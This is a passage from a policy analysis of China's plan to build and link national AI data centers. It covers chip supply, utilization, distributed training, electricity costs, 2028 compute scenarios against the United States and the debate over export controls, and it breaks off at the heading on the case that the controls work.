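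The largest training runs are much harder. Matching 100,000 B300s at 8-bit arithmetic would take 450,000 950DTs, even if Huawei's software were as efficient as Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 in 2026 for all its customers. A cluster of 450,000 chips would also have frequent failures, and Huawei has not published results from a training run on a cluster close to that size.

These limits would matter less to the plan than to China's leading AI developers, because telecom carriers would run most of the plan's data centers and many of their customers will want to use existing models rather than train new ones. The leading developers still have good reason to ask for H200s and to rent Blackwell chips abroad. The cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips that the NDRC announced in July could change that. The best evidence that Chinese chips can also replace Nvidia's for the largest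 training runs would be a technical report on a leading language model trained from scratch on that cluster. The report would include how often the run stopped and what share of the chips' maximum speed it used.

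## What would linking the data centers gain?

Chinese operators could get more computing power without buying more chips by keeping their existing ones busier. Raising utilization from 30% to 60% would provide as much additional computing power as doubling the number of chips at 30% utilization. Linking the data centers would probably gain much less. Reports of 30% utilization cover only some sites and mostly date from 2025 or earlier, and many jobs can't easily move between data centers.

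### How the network is meant to work

Officials compare the network to a power grid. A customer in an eastern city would buy computing power without caring which data center supplied it. Each data center would report its free capacity to a monitoring platform, and a dispatcher would send each job to a suitable site. Chen Yili, of a think tank under the industry ministry, told a 2025 conference that customers would only have to state how much computing power and network capacity they needed, according to Reuters (2025).

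CCTV reported in October 2026 that urgent jobs go to data centers in the east and less urgent ones to the west. The Zhangjiakou cluster serves Beijing with a one-way delay of under 2 milliseconds. Chongqing sends data 2,000 kilometers to Xinjiang, where operators use wind and solar power to train models and then send back the results.

The network has eight national hubs: the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau area, Chengdu–Chongqing, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. The figures below come from Xinhua, Economic Daily, People's Daily and Yicai's *More Than 20 Computing Dispatchers Join the National Network* (2026).

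| Part of the network | Scale |
|---|---|
| National hubs | 8 |
| Data center clusters | 10 |
| Zones for coordinating computing and electricity | 3 |
| Trunk fiber cables around the hubs (end of 2025) | 145 |
| Data routes between hubs and key regions | over 70 |
| AI capacity under monitoring (August 2026) | 1,450 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision |
| Companies using the marketplace | over 10,000 |
| Computing providers in the marketplace | over 200 |

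The monitored capacity is 66% of the national total of 2,185 EFLOPS, which is consistent with the share of over 60% reported by People's Daily. The national total is therefore probably a 16-bit figure too, although officials have not said so.

Two platforms seem to do overlapping work. The industry ministry's platform runs the marketplace and is connecting to systems in 31 provincial-level regions. The NDRC and the National Data Administration have a separate test platform for monitoring and dispatch, which more than 20 dispatch operators had joined by late August. The published counts of users, products and cables are little guide to how much work moves between sites.

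The commercial terms are also unsettled. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's dispatch product, told People's Daily that three questions would have to be settled in practice: how to dispatch jobs, whether one body should do it, and how to divide the profits. The operator of a data center in Shanghai has little reason to send a paying customer to one in Gansu unless it gets a share of the profits.

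### Why some data centers stood idle

After the government approved the hubs in 2022, local officials rushed to build data centers. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published by an Australian defense think tank, describes how provinces competed by offering subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks. Shaanxi was not a hub but built 22 large data centers in the hope of becoming one. Xi Jinping eventually asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

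State investment in these data centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to procurement records reviewed by Reuters. Over the 18 months to July 2025, more than 100 projects were canceled, compared with 11 in 2023. A project manager at a server company said investors had counted on the government and state firms as customers and built without checking demand. Four sources put utilization at around 20% to 30%.

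Many of the sites were also poorly suited to AI. The *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, notes that some have old Nvidia chips or unreliable Chinese ones, and others are too small and scattered. Linking these sites would help find customers for usable machines but would not make outdated or unreliable chips worth renting.

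State-owned companies and government agencies also scatter computing power by keeping servers on their own premises, as Kendra Schaefer points out in DigiChina's collection. She cites a "cloud utilization" rate of 28% in China, against about 60% in the United States. That rate seems to measure how widely organizations use cloud services, so it isn't evidence that Chinese chips are busy 28% of the time.

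### What is higher utilization worth?

At 30% utilization, a million Chinese chips would do as much useful work as 300,000 chips at full utilization.

| Change | Capacity | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 units at 30% | 30 |
| Raise utilization to 60% | 100 units at 60% | 60 |
| Buy more chips and use them equally badly | 200 units at 30% | 60 |
| Buy more chips and use only the new ones well | 100 units at 30%, 50 at 60% | 60 |

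Doubling utilization would therefore add as much computing power as 500,000 to a million new chips, depending on how heavily the new ones were used. At $20,000 each, those chips would cost $10 billion to $20 billion. A million chips would meet the plan's needs for more than eight months, based on the earlier estimate of 1.4 million a year.

The gain is much smaller if only some sites are underused. If 20 of the 100 units run at 30% and the other 80 already run at 60%, bringing the 20 up to 60% raises useful work from 54 units to 60, or by 11%. The added work equals that of 100,000 new chips used at 60%.

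The second example is probably closer to conditions in late 2026. China's AI capacity grew 177% in the year to June 2026, so only about 36% of the June 2026 capacity existed when Reuters's sources gave their estimates. Demand has grown too. One industrial computing center in Shandong reported utilization near 100% in October, according to Economic Daily, and large internet companies cannot get enough chips. One center is weak evidence about the average, but it would be surprising if utilization everywhere were still as low as in 2025.

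Idle machines could become common again. Bernstein analyst Qingyuan Lin expects the domestic supply of inference chips to exceed demand by 2028, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*.

Chinese sources also use "utilization" to mean different things. An official glossary on the Beijing city government's website defines it as the share of server racks in use. The government's *Action Plan for Green and Low-Carbon Data Centers* (2024) used the same measure for its national target of 60% by the end of 2025. Data centers could meet that target even if their chips were almost idle. The Strategist contrasts utilization of 20% to 30% with the 60% target, which may overstate the shortfall if the two figures measure different things.

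### The 2026 limits on new data centers

Beijing is also trying to prevent more bad sites from being built. The NDRC and two other agencies have reportedly issued guidance that bars local governments and state-owned companies from building small data centers, defined by limits of 300 million yuan ($44 million), 1,000 racks and 2,500 kilowatts. Under it, medium-sized projects need advance approval, and large ones must be built in the national hubs. A 2,500-kilowatt site could power only four of Huawei's 384-chip systems, even before counting the power needed for cooling.

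According to USCC, projects outside the hubs lose subsidies and grid access under the guidance, and a developer that misreports a project's size cannot file a new one for three years. The agencies do not seem to have published the guidance. Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) treated it as a rumor in early July, and USCC staff still called it "reportedly" issued two weeks later.

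Although this text is not well documented, earlier measures clearly show the policy direction. The 2024 action plan already steered large data centers toward the hubs and discouraged new ones in cities where existing sites had filled less than half their racks. Reuters reported that in 2025 the NDRC barred local governments from taking part in small projects and planned to require signed customers and a minimum utilization rate.

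The commission's staff describe the 2026 guidance as a shift from promoting data centers to "centrally rationing" them. That fairly describes who may build and where, but it describes the total less accurately, since the government wants national AI capacity to more than quadruple by 2030. The staff also infer that China believes it can compete on efficiency rather than scale, but the government plans to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centers, so it evidently wants both.

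Small sites will still serve nearby users. TMTPost (2026) reported that Guangdong's plan for computing up to 2030, issued in November 2026, includes converting old, small data centers into efficient local ones. China Mobile is building a distributed network for inference. Operators will probably build fewer new small sites and reuse more old ones.

### Which jobs can move?

Distance matters less than critics of the western data centers often suggest. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, so a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cover 2,000 kilometers. In July 2025, many remote sites still missed the official 20-millisecond target for delay, a project manager told Reuters. By the end of that year, delays from every province to the hubs were below 20 milliseconds, according to People's Daily.

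A chatbot user would not notice such a delay, because the model may take a second or more to process a long prompt. The delay would matter for stock trading and factory robots. It would also matter for a program that looks something up in an eastern database 100 times in a row, because a 20-millisecond round trip for each lookup would add two seconds in total.

Moving large amounts of data is often the harder problem. Sending a petabyte of video over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days. Operators can install faster connections, but these add to costs, and The Strategist lists transmission costs among the reasons western sites failed to attract work.

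Mixed chip types divide the network further, and Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* identifies the gap between Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN as one of the main hurdles. A dispatcher can send a job only to sites where the job's software already runs. Selling model output by the token partly avoids this problem, because the operator adapts each popular model once for each kind of chip and customers don't deal with the chips directly. The industry ministry's marketplace already offers more than 300 models.

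Data rules also limit which computing jobs can move to other data centers. Banks, hospitals and government offices often have to keep sensitive records on systems they control. Data from Hong Kong and Macau is subject to separate legal systems, so the Shaoguan cluster in Guangdong has set up a special operation to process it and return the results, according to CCTV.

Rendering, scientific simulation, processing large batches of documents, and inference with common models are therefore the easiest work to move between data centers. A hundred idle chips at each of 50 sites can do plenty of this work, as long as the jobs divide into small pieces.

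### Can distant sites train one model?

Chips working on the same model have to exchange data constantly, so linking 50 sites does not produce a single 5,000-chip training machine. If two sites 2,000 kilometers apart each computed half of every layer of an 80-layer model with 70 billion weights, they would have to exchange results about 160 times per token. At 10 milliseconds per exchange, signal travel alone would take 1.6 seconds. A single H200 could produce more than 100 tokens in that time.

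Giving each site a full copy of the model and different training data works better. The sites then only have to combine their corrections to the weights. At 16 bits each, the corrections for 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes, which takes 2.8 seconds to send at 400 gigabits per second. If the sites exchange corrections after every 10-second training step, training takes up to 28% longer. If they exchange them once every 500 steps, the delay is negligible, but the copies drift apart between exchanges.

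Researchers have found ways to control that drift. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The largest model in those tests had only 400 million parameters.

In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips spent at least 83% of their time computing. DeepSeek used 18 times as many chips for V3, all in one cluster.

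Google worked at a much larger scale when it trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 across several data centers connected by its own fast links. Each site had a large cluster of identical chips, and Google controlled the whole system. A few big hubs with the same Huawei systems might manage something similar, but hundreds of local sites with different chips and owners could not.

Chinese researchers are trying to link data centers. In December 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a state-backed network had pooled computing centers across 2,000 kilometers at 98% of the efficiency of a single site. That figure comes from the project leader and means little without the number of chips and the size of the model.

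Reinforcement learning may suit scattered sites better. The model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts is inference, so distant sites can do it separately and send the text to a central cluster that updates the weights. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025.

### How far does cheap power help?

Cheaper electricity is the main reason to put data centers in the west. Xinhua reported that green power costs about 0.35 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, where outside air can cool servers for nearly ten months a year. The Strategist gives solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan in the west and as high as 0.43 yuan in the east.

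Those savings are modest next to the cost of chips. In Huawei's 384-chip system, each chip's share of the power is about 1.5 kilowatts. Running a chip at that power all year would cost about $450 less at 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour than at 0.43. But a $20,000 chip costs $4,000 a year if its owner replaces it after five years. The saving disappears if the western site has so few customers that it does about a tenth less work than the eastern one.

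Cheap power also makes up for only part of the inefficiency of Chinese chips. Chinese industrial power is about 30% cheaper than American power on average, according to Bank of America analysts cited by Reuters. But Nvidia's early Blackwell rack performs 2.3 times as many operations per watt as Huawei's 384-chip system, as the table shows.

| Chips and power price | Electricity bill for the same work |
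|---|---|
| Nvidia, US price | 100 |
| Huawei, Chinese price | about 160 |
| Huawei, Chinese price with a 50% subsidy | about 80 |

Chinese sites have a lower electricity bill than American ones only if they get the subsidy that some receive for using Chinese chips. Newer Nvidia systems would shift the comparison back toward the United States. China's more important advantage is that it has power available. Morgan Stanley expected American data centers to be 44 gigawatts short of power between 2025 and 2028. A Chinese operator can more easily get the extra power that less efficient chips need, provided it can get the chips.

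### Inner Mongolia's plan

Inner Mongolia has bet most heavily on this advantage. It had 277 EFLOPS of AI computing in May 2026, about 17% of the national total, and planned to invest 731 billion yuan. Projects in operation accounted for only 7.46% of that sum, so Trivium China inferred a more than tenfold expansion over the coming years.

Capacity will probably grow less than tenfold, even if all the money arrives. About 677 billion yuan remains to be invested. Spending 60% of it on chips at $20,000 each would buy 3 million, more than Chinese companies are likely to ship in all of 2026. If each chip does 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, they would add about 1,500 EFLOPS, bringing the total to roughly six times the present capacity. Some of the investment will overlap with the national plan or come from private companies, so it should not be added to the 2 trillion yuan.

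Inner Mongolia's government set a policy in 2024 that large data centers should go to the Horinger cluster, where at least 80% of their electricity should be green. It also offers a share of new wind and solar development to AI centers that cost at least 10 billion yuan and exceed 10 EFLOPS. By October 2026, more than 85% of the cluster's electricity was green, according to CCTV.

Xinjiang has cheap power but is not one of the eight hubs, so it depends more on partners. Chongqing's *Implementation Plan for a New Energy and Computing Hub* (2026) backs a joint base in Xinjiang with clusters of at least 10,000 chips. Chongqing aims to have 100 EFLOPS of AI computing available for dispatch by 2027, including capacity in the city itself.

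### Can data centers use up the surplus?

Ma argues that Beijing wants data centers to use up wasted wind and solar power, and also to create demand at home for solar panels whose export has annoyed other countries. He does not estimate how many panels the data centers could absorb. The surplus of power and the surplus of panels differ greatly in size.

Chinese data centers used 170 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts that they will use 479 in 2030. Meeting the whole increase with solar panels would take about 270 gigawatts of capacity, assuming the panels average 13% of their maximum output. China exported around 236 gigawatts of panels in 2024, so five years of data center growth would absorb little more than one year of exports at that rate.

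Data centers could do more to reduce wasted power. In the first half of 2025, grid operators turned away 6.6% of China's solar output and 34% of Tibet's. If they turned away 6.6% of the 5,500 terawatt-hours that Wood Mackenzie expects from renewables in 2030, they would waste about 360 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the forecast growth in data center demand.

Most wasted solar power is available around midday, but owners of expensive chips want to run them all night too. A data center company near Zhangjiakou already schedules more work when wind and solar power are plentiful and draws on batteries when they drop, according to People's Daily. Training runs and batch jobs can shift by a few hours. For other work, western data centers will need batteries or grid power, much of which still comes from coal.

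## How far would the plan narrow the gap with the United States?

Even with the plan, the gap in AI computing power will probably widen through 2028, though the plan could make it widen less. The plan's yearly budget is about a twelfth of what four American companies expect to spend in 2026. American data centers will probably have around ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones at the end of 2026. That ratio would fall by 2028 only if China produced far more chips than most forecasters expect.

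### Spending

Spending under the plan would be about $59 billion a year. In June, Bloomberg compared that with the $725 billion that leading American companies were setting aside for AI in 2026. Trivium China called the plan's headline number "peanuts," using a figure of $760 billion for the American spending.

The latest company results are in line with those figures. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, about 12 times the plan's yearly budget, according to Fitzgerald's regular tally of their capital spending, *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. At that pace, they would spend the equivalent of the plan's five-year budget in a little over four months. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, or 17 times the plan's yearly budget.

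| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 |
| Google | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | about 45 |
| Meta | 34.9 |
| Tencent | 12.0 |

The American total includes some spending that has little to do with AI. For example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. The total also includes the four companies' spending on data centers outside the United States, but it leaves out Oracle and many smaller cloud companies.

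The Chinese figure leaves out much more, because the plan's budget excludes private companies. The NDRC's forecast for all investors is 4 trillion yuan over five years, or about $118 billion a year. Using that figure reduces the American lead in spending to about 6 to 1. The forecast may be too low. If Tencent kept spending at its third-quarter rate, its spending alone would equal about 40% of the forecast's yearly average, although some of it may be abroad or unrelated to AI. If Chinese investors spent twice the forecast, the American lead would be about 3 to 1.

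### What a dollar buys

Bloomberg noted that Chinese data centers generally cost less to build because labor, components and construction are cheaper and local governments offer incentives. But Chinese chips provide less computing power for the money. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in Epoch AI's data center directory, allows a rough estimate of the combined effect. The Huawei site, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, cost an estimated $6.4 billion and provides about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

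The table compares it with a site full of Nvidia B200s. The comparison uses the midpoint of Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, and assumes that each B200 needs 2 kilowatts and equals 2.5 H100s.

| | Huawei's Horinger site | Site with Nvidia B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per gigawatt | $38 billion | $55 billion |
| H100-equivalents per gigawatt | 480,000 | 1,250,000 |
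| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $44,000 |

The Chinese site costs about 30% less per gigawatt but 80% more per unit of computing power. These figures are unaudited estimates. Epoch AI probably calculated the site's cost from its power capacity, because it gives the planned expansion almost exactly the same cost per megawatt. The site also uses Huawei's older chips.

*Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a similar figure. It tentatively estimates that the export controls make computing about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

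Adjusting for the 80% higher cost of Chinese chips raises the American lead over the plan alone from 12:1 to about 22:1, and the lead over all Chinese investors from 6:1 to about 11:1. The 11:1 ratio is probably too high, since private Chinese companies can buy some American chips. For inference that depends mainly on memory bandwidth, Chinese chips may not cost more.

### China's official totals

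China's official total for AI computing was 1,882 EFLOPS in March 2026, according to the NDRC figures in China Daily, and 2,185 in June, according to Xinhua. Capacity grew 177% in the year to June, but growth slowed from an average of 34% a quarter between June 2025 and March 2026 to 16% in the quarter to June.

The monitoring data suggest that these are 16-bit figures, but officials have not confirmed it. At 8 bits, the same totals would represent far fewer chips:

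| If the official figures are for | March 2026 (million H100-equivalents) | June 2026 (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 8-bit operations | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 8-bit operations on sparse data | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Officials have also not explained exactly what they count. The totals may include older processors that are of little use for today's models, and may leave out smuggled chips that owners don't report. They presumably exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The US government does not publish a comparable total, so any comparison has to use private estimates, which usually count chips.

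Inner Mongolia provides another check on the precision. In May, Trivium China put the region's capacity at 277 EFLOPS and compared it to Colossus 1, a single site in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI. At 16 bits, 277 EFLOPS would be about 280,000 H100s. Musk said in July 2025 that Colossus 1 had 230,000 chips, 30,000 of them from the newer Blackwell generation, which comes to about 275,000 H100-equivalents. The two capacities are therefore about equal if the official figure is for 16-bit operations. But Trivium may have assumed 16-bit precision to make the comparison, so the match doesn't confirm it.

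Satellite images provide more independent evidence. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power capacity from the type, size and number of its cooling units, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips it probably contains. They estimate that it holds about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). They think another site in Inner Mongolia, owned by the data center company VNET, is at least as large.

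If the regional total were for 8-bit operations, all of Inner Mongolia would have only 140,000 H100-equivalents. These two sites alone would provide more than that, although part of the Huawei site may have opened after May. The 16-bit reading is more plausible because it leaves room for the region's many other data centers.

Cottier and Bye estimate that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has a capacity of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times that of Huawei's Horinger site. If the estimate is right, this one American site has about half as much AI computing power as China's official total.

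### Shares of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the best recent estimate of national shares of AI compute. It traced AI chips using customs records and domestic production data. In October 2026, it reported that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

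| Estimate | Date of data | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | 75% | 15% | Advanced chips suited to AI |
| Epoch AI, clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Performance of known groups of AI chips |
| Epoch AI, customs records | reported October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Chips by country of destination since 2022 |

China's share seems to have fallen from 15% to 10%, but the methods differ too much to be sure. For its older estimate, Epoch AI counted the clusters it could identify, so the result depended on which owners disclosed theirs. Customs records cover more of the ordinary purchases but may miss smuggled chips or list them under the country where smugglers first sent them.

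Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures include their data centers outside the United States.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. China's 10% would be 1.7 million, close to the 1.9 million that the official March figure represents at 16 bits. Adding the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rented abroad in 2026 would bring Chinese users' share to up to 16%. The real share is probably lower, because the world total has grown since then.

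### Three scenarios to 2028

The scenarios below estimate the computing power in each country's data centers at the end of 2028. The American figures start from 72% of the 17.1 million, which the scenarios treat as the total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. The scenarios assume that Nvidia will produce 48 million in 2027 and that 72% of its output will go to the United States.

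This leaves out other American chips. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei is expected to produce in all of 2026.

The Chinese figures start from the official total for June, read as 16-bit, and assume that it keeps growing by 16% a quarter until the end of 2026. That gives 3 million H100-equivalents. Chinese chipmakers then add the following:

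- **Low:** Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. It produces about 0.4 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 1 million in 2028, and other Chinese companies together produce as much as Huawei.
- **Middle:** Huawei also makes 750,000 chips a year with slower memory, as it planned to in 2026. It produces 0.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 1.4 million in 2028, and other companies again match it.
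- **High:** Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, or about 2 million H100-equivalents. In 2028 it smuggles in ten times as much memory as it can buy at home and produces 11 million. Other companies produce as much as in the middle case.

The 4 million figure comes from a high-output case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which found that even this many chips would provide only about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia produces that year. The 11 million figure comes from Epoch AI, which considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion.

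| | End of 2026 | 2028, low | 2028, middle | 2028, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (million H100-equivalents) | 3.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 18 |
| United States (million H100-equivalents) | 29 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| US total as a multiple of China's | 9.7 | 23 | 19 | 7.5 |
| Difference (million H100-equivalents) | 26 | 130 | 128 | 117 |

The ratio of American to Chinese computing power falls only in the high case. Even then, the absolute gap more than quadruples, because the United States starts from a much larger base. In the other two cases, China's computing power roughly doubles in two years, while the American total grows more than fourfold.

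If Huawei runs out of foreign memory, it will fall further behind Nvidia in yearly output, even as it makes more chips from Chinese parts. Nvidia's lead was about 26 to 1 in 2026, when Huawei used both Chinese and foreign memory. Counting only chips with Chinese memory can give a more hopeful picture for China, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead on that measure would shrink from about 200 to 1 in 2026 to 100 to 1 in 2028.

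Two other figures suggest the low and middle cases are reasonable. China's official target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 implies about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, slightly below the low case. Rhodium Group expected American compute in 2027 to be 12 times China's under strict enforcement, and 6 times if renting, smuggling and H200 sales continued. In the middle case, American compute is 14 times China's at the end of 2027, or 8 times if Chinese companies also have the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong and the 2.8 million H100-equivalents they were expected to rent abroad, according to the forecast in ServerNews.

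Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, but it measures compute in gigawatts. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, so China could gain a larger share of the world's AI electricity use while its share of computing power fell.

China also compares better with the United States on memory bandwidth. By that measure, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using only Chinese memory to grow from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. The gap in the ability to run models for users may therefore be smaller than the scenarios suggest.

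China's position could improve after 2028, when its memory makers should be producing much more. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

### How much would the plan itself add?

At Horinger's cost per unit of computing power, the plan's yearly budget would buy about 750,000 H100-equivalents. Over five years it would buy 3.7 million, less than a quarter of what American data centers probably added in 2026 alone. Cheaper and better Chinese chips would raise the figure in later years.

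If the plan started buying in 2027, it could account for at most 1.5 million of the 7.3 million chips in the middle case. Without those chips, the American lead in 2028 would be 23 to 1 instead of 19 to 1.

The effect would probably be smaller. As long as Chinese factories can't fill their orders, the plan's money mostly determines who gets the chips, many of which private companies would have bought anyway. The effect would be larger if the plan paid for new chip and memory factories, or if guaranteed orders persuaded manufacturers to build them sooner. Most of that extra production would come after 2028.

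Buying American chips would make a bigger difference in the short run. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. They would also double the 3 million H100-equivalents China is likely to have at the end of 2026. Washington had approved fewer than 1 million chips by May, and Beijing has let in only a small fraction of them.

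### What could slow the United States?

Electricity is probably the most serious limit. The scenarios assume that 72 million H100-equivalents are added in 2028, which would take about 8 million of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If each needs 4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, they would need about 33 gigawatts of new power in a single year. More efficient chips would reduce that, but Morgan Stanley's forecast of a shortage suggests power will still be tight. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap.

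Financing is another risk. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. They can borrow, but they will find it harder to keep increasing their spending if lenders or shareholders lose confidence. An abrupt stop is less likely, partly because they have already signed large contracts. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, Fitzgerald reports.

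Construction delays also affect the gap. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late. Public opposition could cause more delays. Semafor's *China's $300 billion plan to build more data centers* (2026) describes a growing backlash in the United States against new AI infrastructure. Developers blocked at one site may build in another state or country, so local bans would reduce the American total by less than the size of the blocked projects.

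These problems would have to cut American additions of computing power to about 60% below the forecast to keep the ratio at its 2026 level. If the United States added half as much in 2027 and 2028 as the scenarios assume, it would still have 11 times as much computing power as China in the middle case.

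## Does the plan show that export controls are working or failing?

The plan is weak evidence either way, because supporters and critics of the controls would both expect Beijing to spend heavily on Chinese chips. The results so far are more informative. Chinese AI companies have much less computing power than they want, in large part because of the controls, but their best models trail American ones by only about three to six months. Nobody can yet tell whether a stronger Chinese chip industry will eventually make up for the computing power China has lost.

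### What would count as working?

Export controls work if China ends up with less AI computing power than it would have had without them, pays more for it, or gets it later. Nobody can observe what would have happened if China had been able to buy any chip it wanted. A country can build up its own chip industry and still have less computing power than it would have had without the controls.

A hypothetical country would have 9 million AI chips without export controls, 8 million of them imported. With controls, it imports only 1 million, but its own factories make 4 million instead of 1 million. Its chip industry is four times as large, but it has 44% fewer chips overall. Without controls, its total would have grown by 30% a year. If the new factories raise that growth to 60%, the country reaches the total it would have had without controls in a little under three years and then exceeds it.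 If they raise it to only 40%, catching up takes about eight years.

Critics of the controls are in effect predicting the faster case. In the middle scenario for 2028, China's computing power grows by about 56% a year, while the American total more than doubles each year. If China's computing power would have grown at roughly the American rate with free access to Nvidia's chips, the amount it loses to the controls will still be increasing in 2028.

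Cutting China's chip supply serves the controls' military and technological aims only if the loss of computing power also weakens China's AI or reduces its use.

| Evidence | If the controls work | If they backfire | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Chinese companies want to buy | Nvidia chips | Chinese chips, without pressure | Nvidia chips, which Beijing limits |
| Chinese chip output | Grows but falls short of demand | Soon meets demand at home | Growing fast, well short of demand |
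| Chinese chips abroad | Few sales | Growing share of foreign markets | First sales efforts |
| US chip research | Little affected | Shrinks for lack of revenue | No clear sign of harm |
| Chinese AI | Falls behind or serves fewer users | Keeps pace | Months behind, with limits on users |

The plan's 80% minimum is slightly more informative than its budget. It suggests that buyers still prefer foreign chips, which supports the view that the controls have kept China on worse hardware. But the minimum also guarantees a market for Chinese chips, and critics of the controls expect that to help the chips improve.

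### The case that the controls backfire

Jensen Huang, who leads Nvidia, is the best-known critic of the controls. In written remarks to Congress on 1 December 2026, he argued that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). On an earnings call in 2025, he said that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad." He accepts that national security requires some limits on sales.

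Huang's argument depends on a chain of events. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips order from Huawei instead. Those orders pay for Huawei's next chip, and its customers' engineers fix the software. Eventually the chips are good enough to sell in other countries, where they compete with Nvidia's. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports Huang's warning this week that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market.

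Some officials agree. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. On this view, the United States benefits more from Chinese developers relying on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, than from withholding computing power.

There is evidence for the early steps in Huang's argument. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and IDC put it at 34% in the first half of 2026. Chinese chipmakers are earning more, and many outside developers now work on Huawei's software. There is much less evidence for the last step, success abroad. Huawei has begun to seek foreign customers, but it can't meet demand at home.

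Huang also says the controls cost American companies revenue that would pay for research. In 2025 he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry." Sales of $50 billion would be about 11% of Nvidia's total at its current rate. Nvidia has probably lost less than that, because it can sell most of the chips elsewhere as long as TSMC can't make enough to meet demand. The argument is stronger for companies that make chipmaking tools. China provided 37% of Applied Materials' revenue in its 2024 fiscal year, and a machine designed for an older factory may have few other buyers.

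Beijing itself now guarantees Huawei a market, which gives supporters of the controls a good answer to the claim that the controls created that guarantee. Washington offered China the H200, but Chinese officials kept most of the chips out. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had pushed for sales but acknowledged in December 2025 that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence.

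Critics can reply that Beijing might have been less determined to become self-reliant if Washington had never cut off supplies. That is plausible, since Chinese companies bought nearly all their best AI chips from Nvidia before 2022, and earlier self-reliance targets had failed. But that argument is about what Washington should have done in 2022. Reopening sales now would not restore the old market unless Beijing let Chinese companies buy the chips.

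### The case that the controls work

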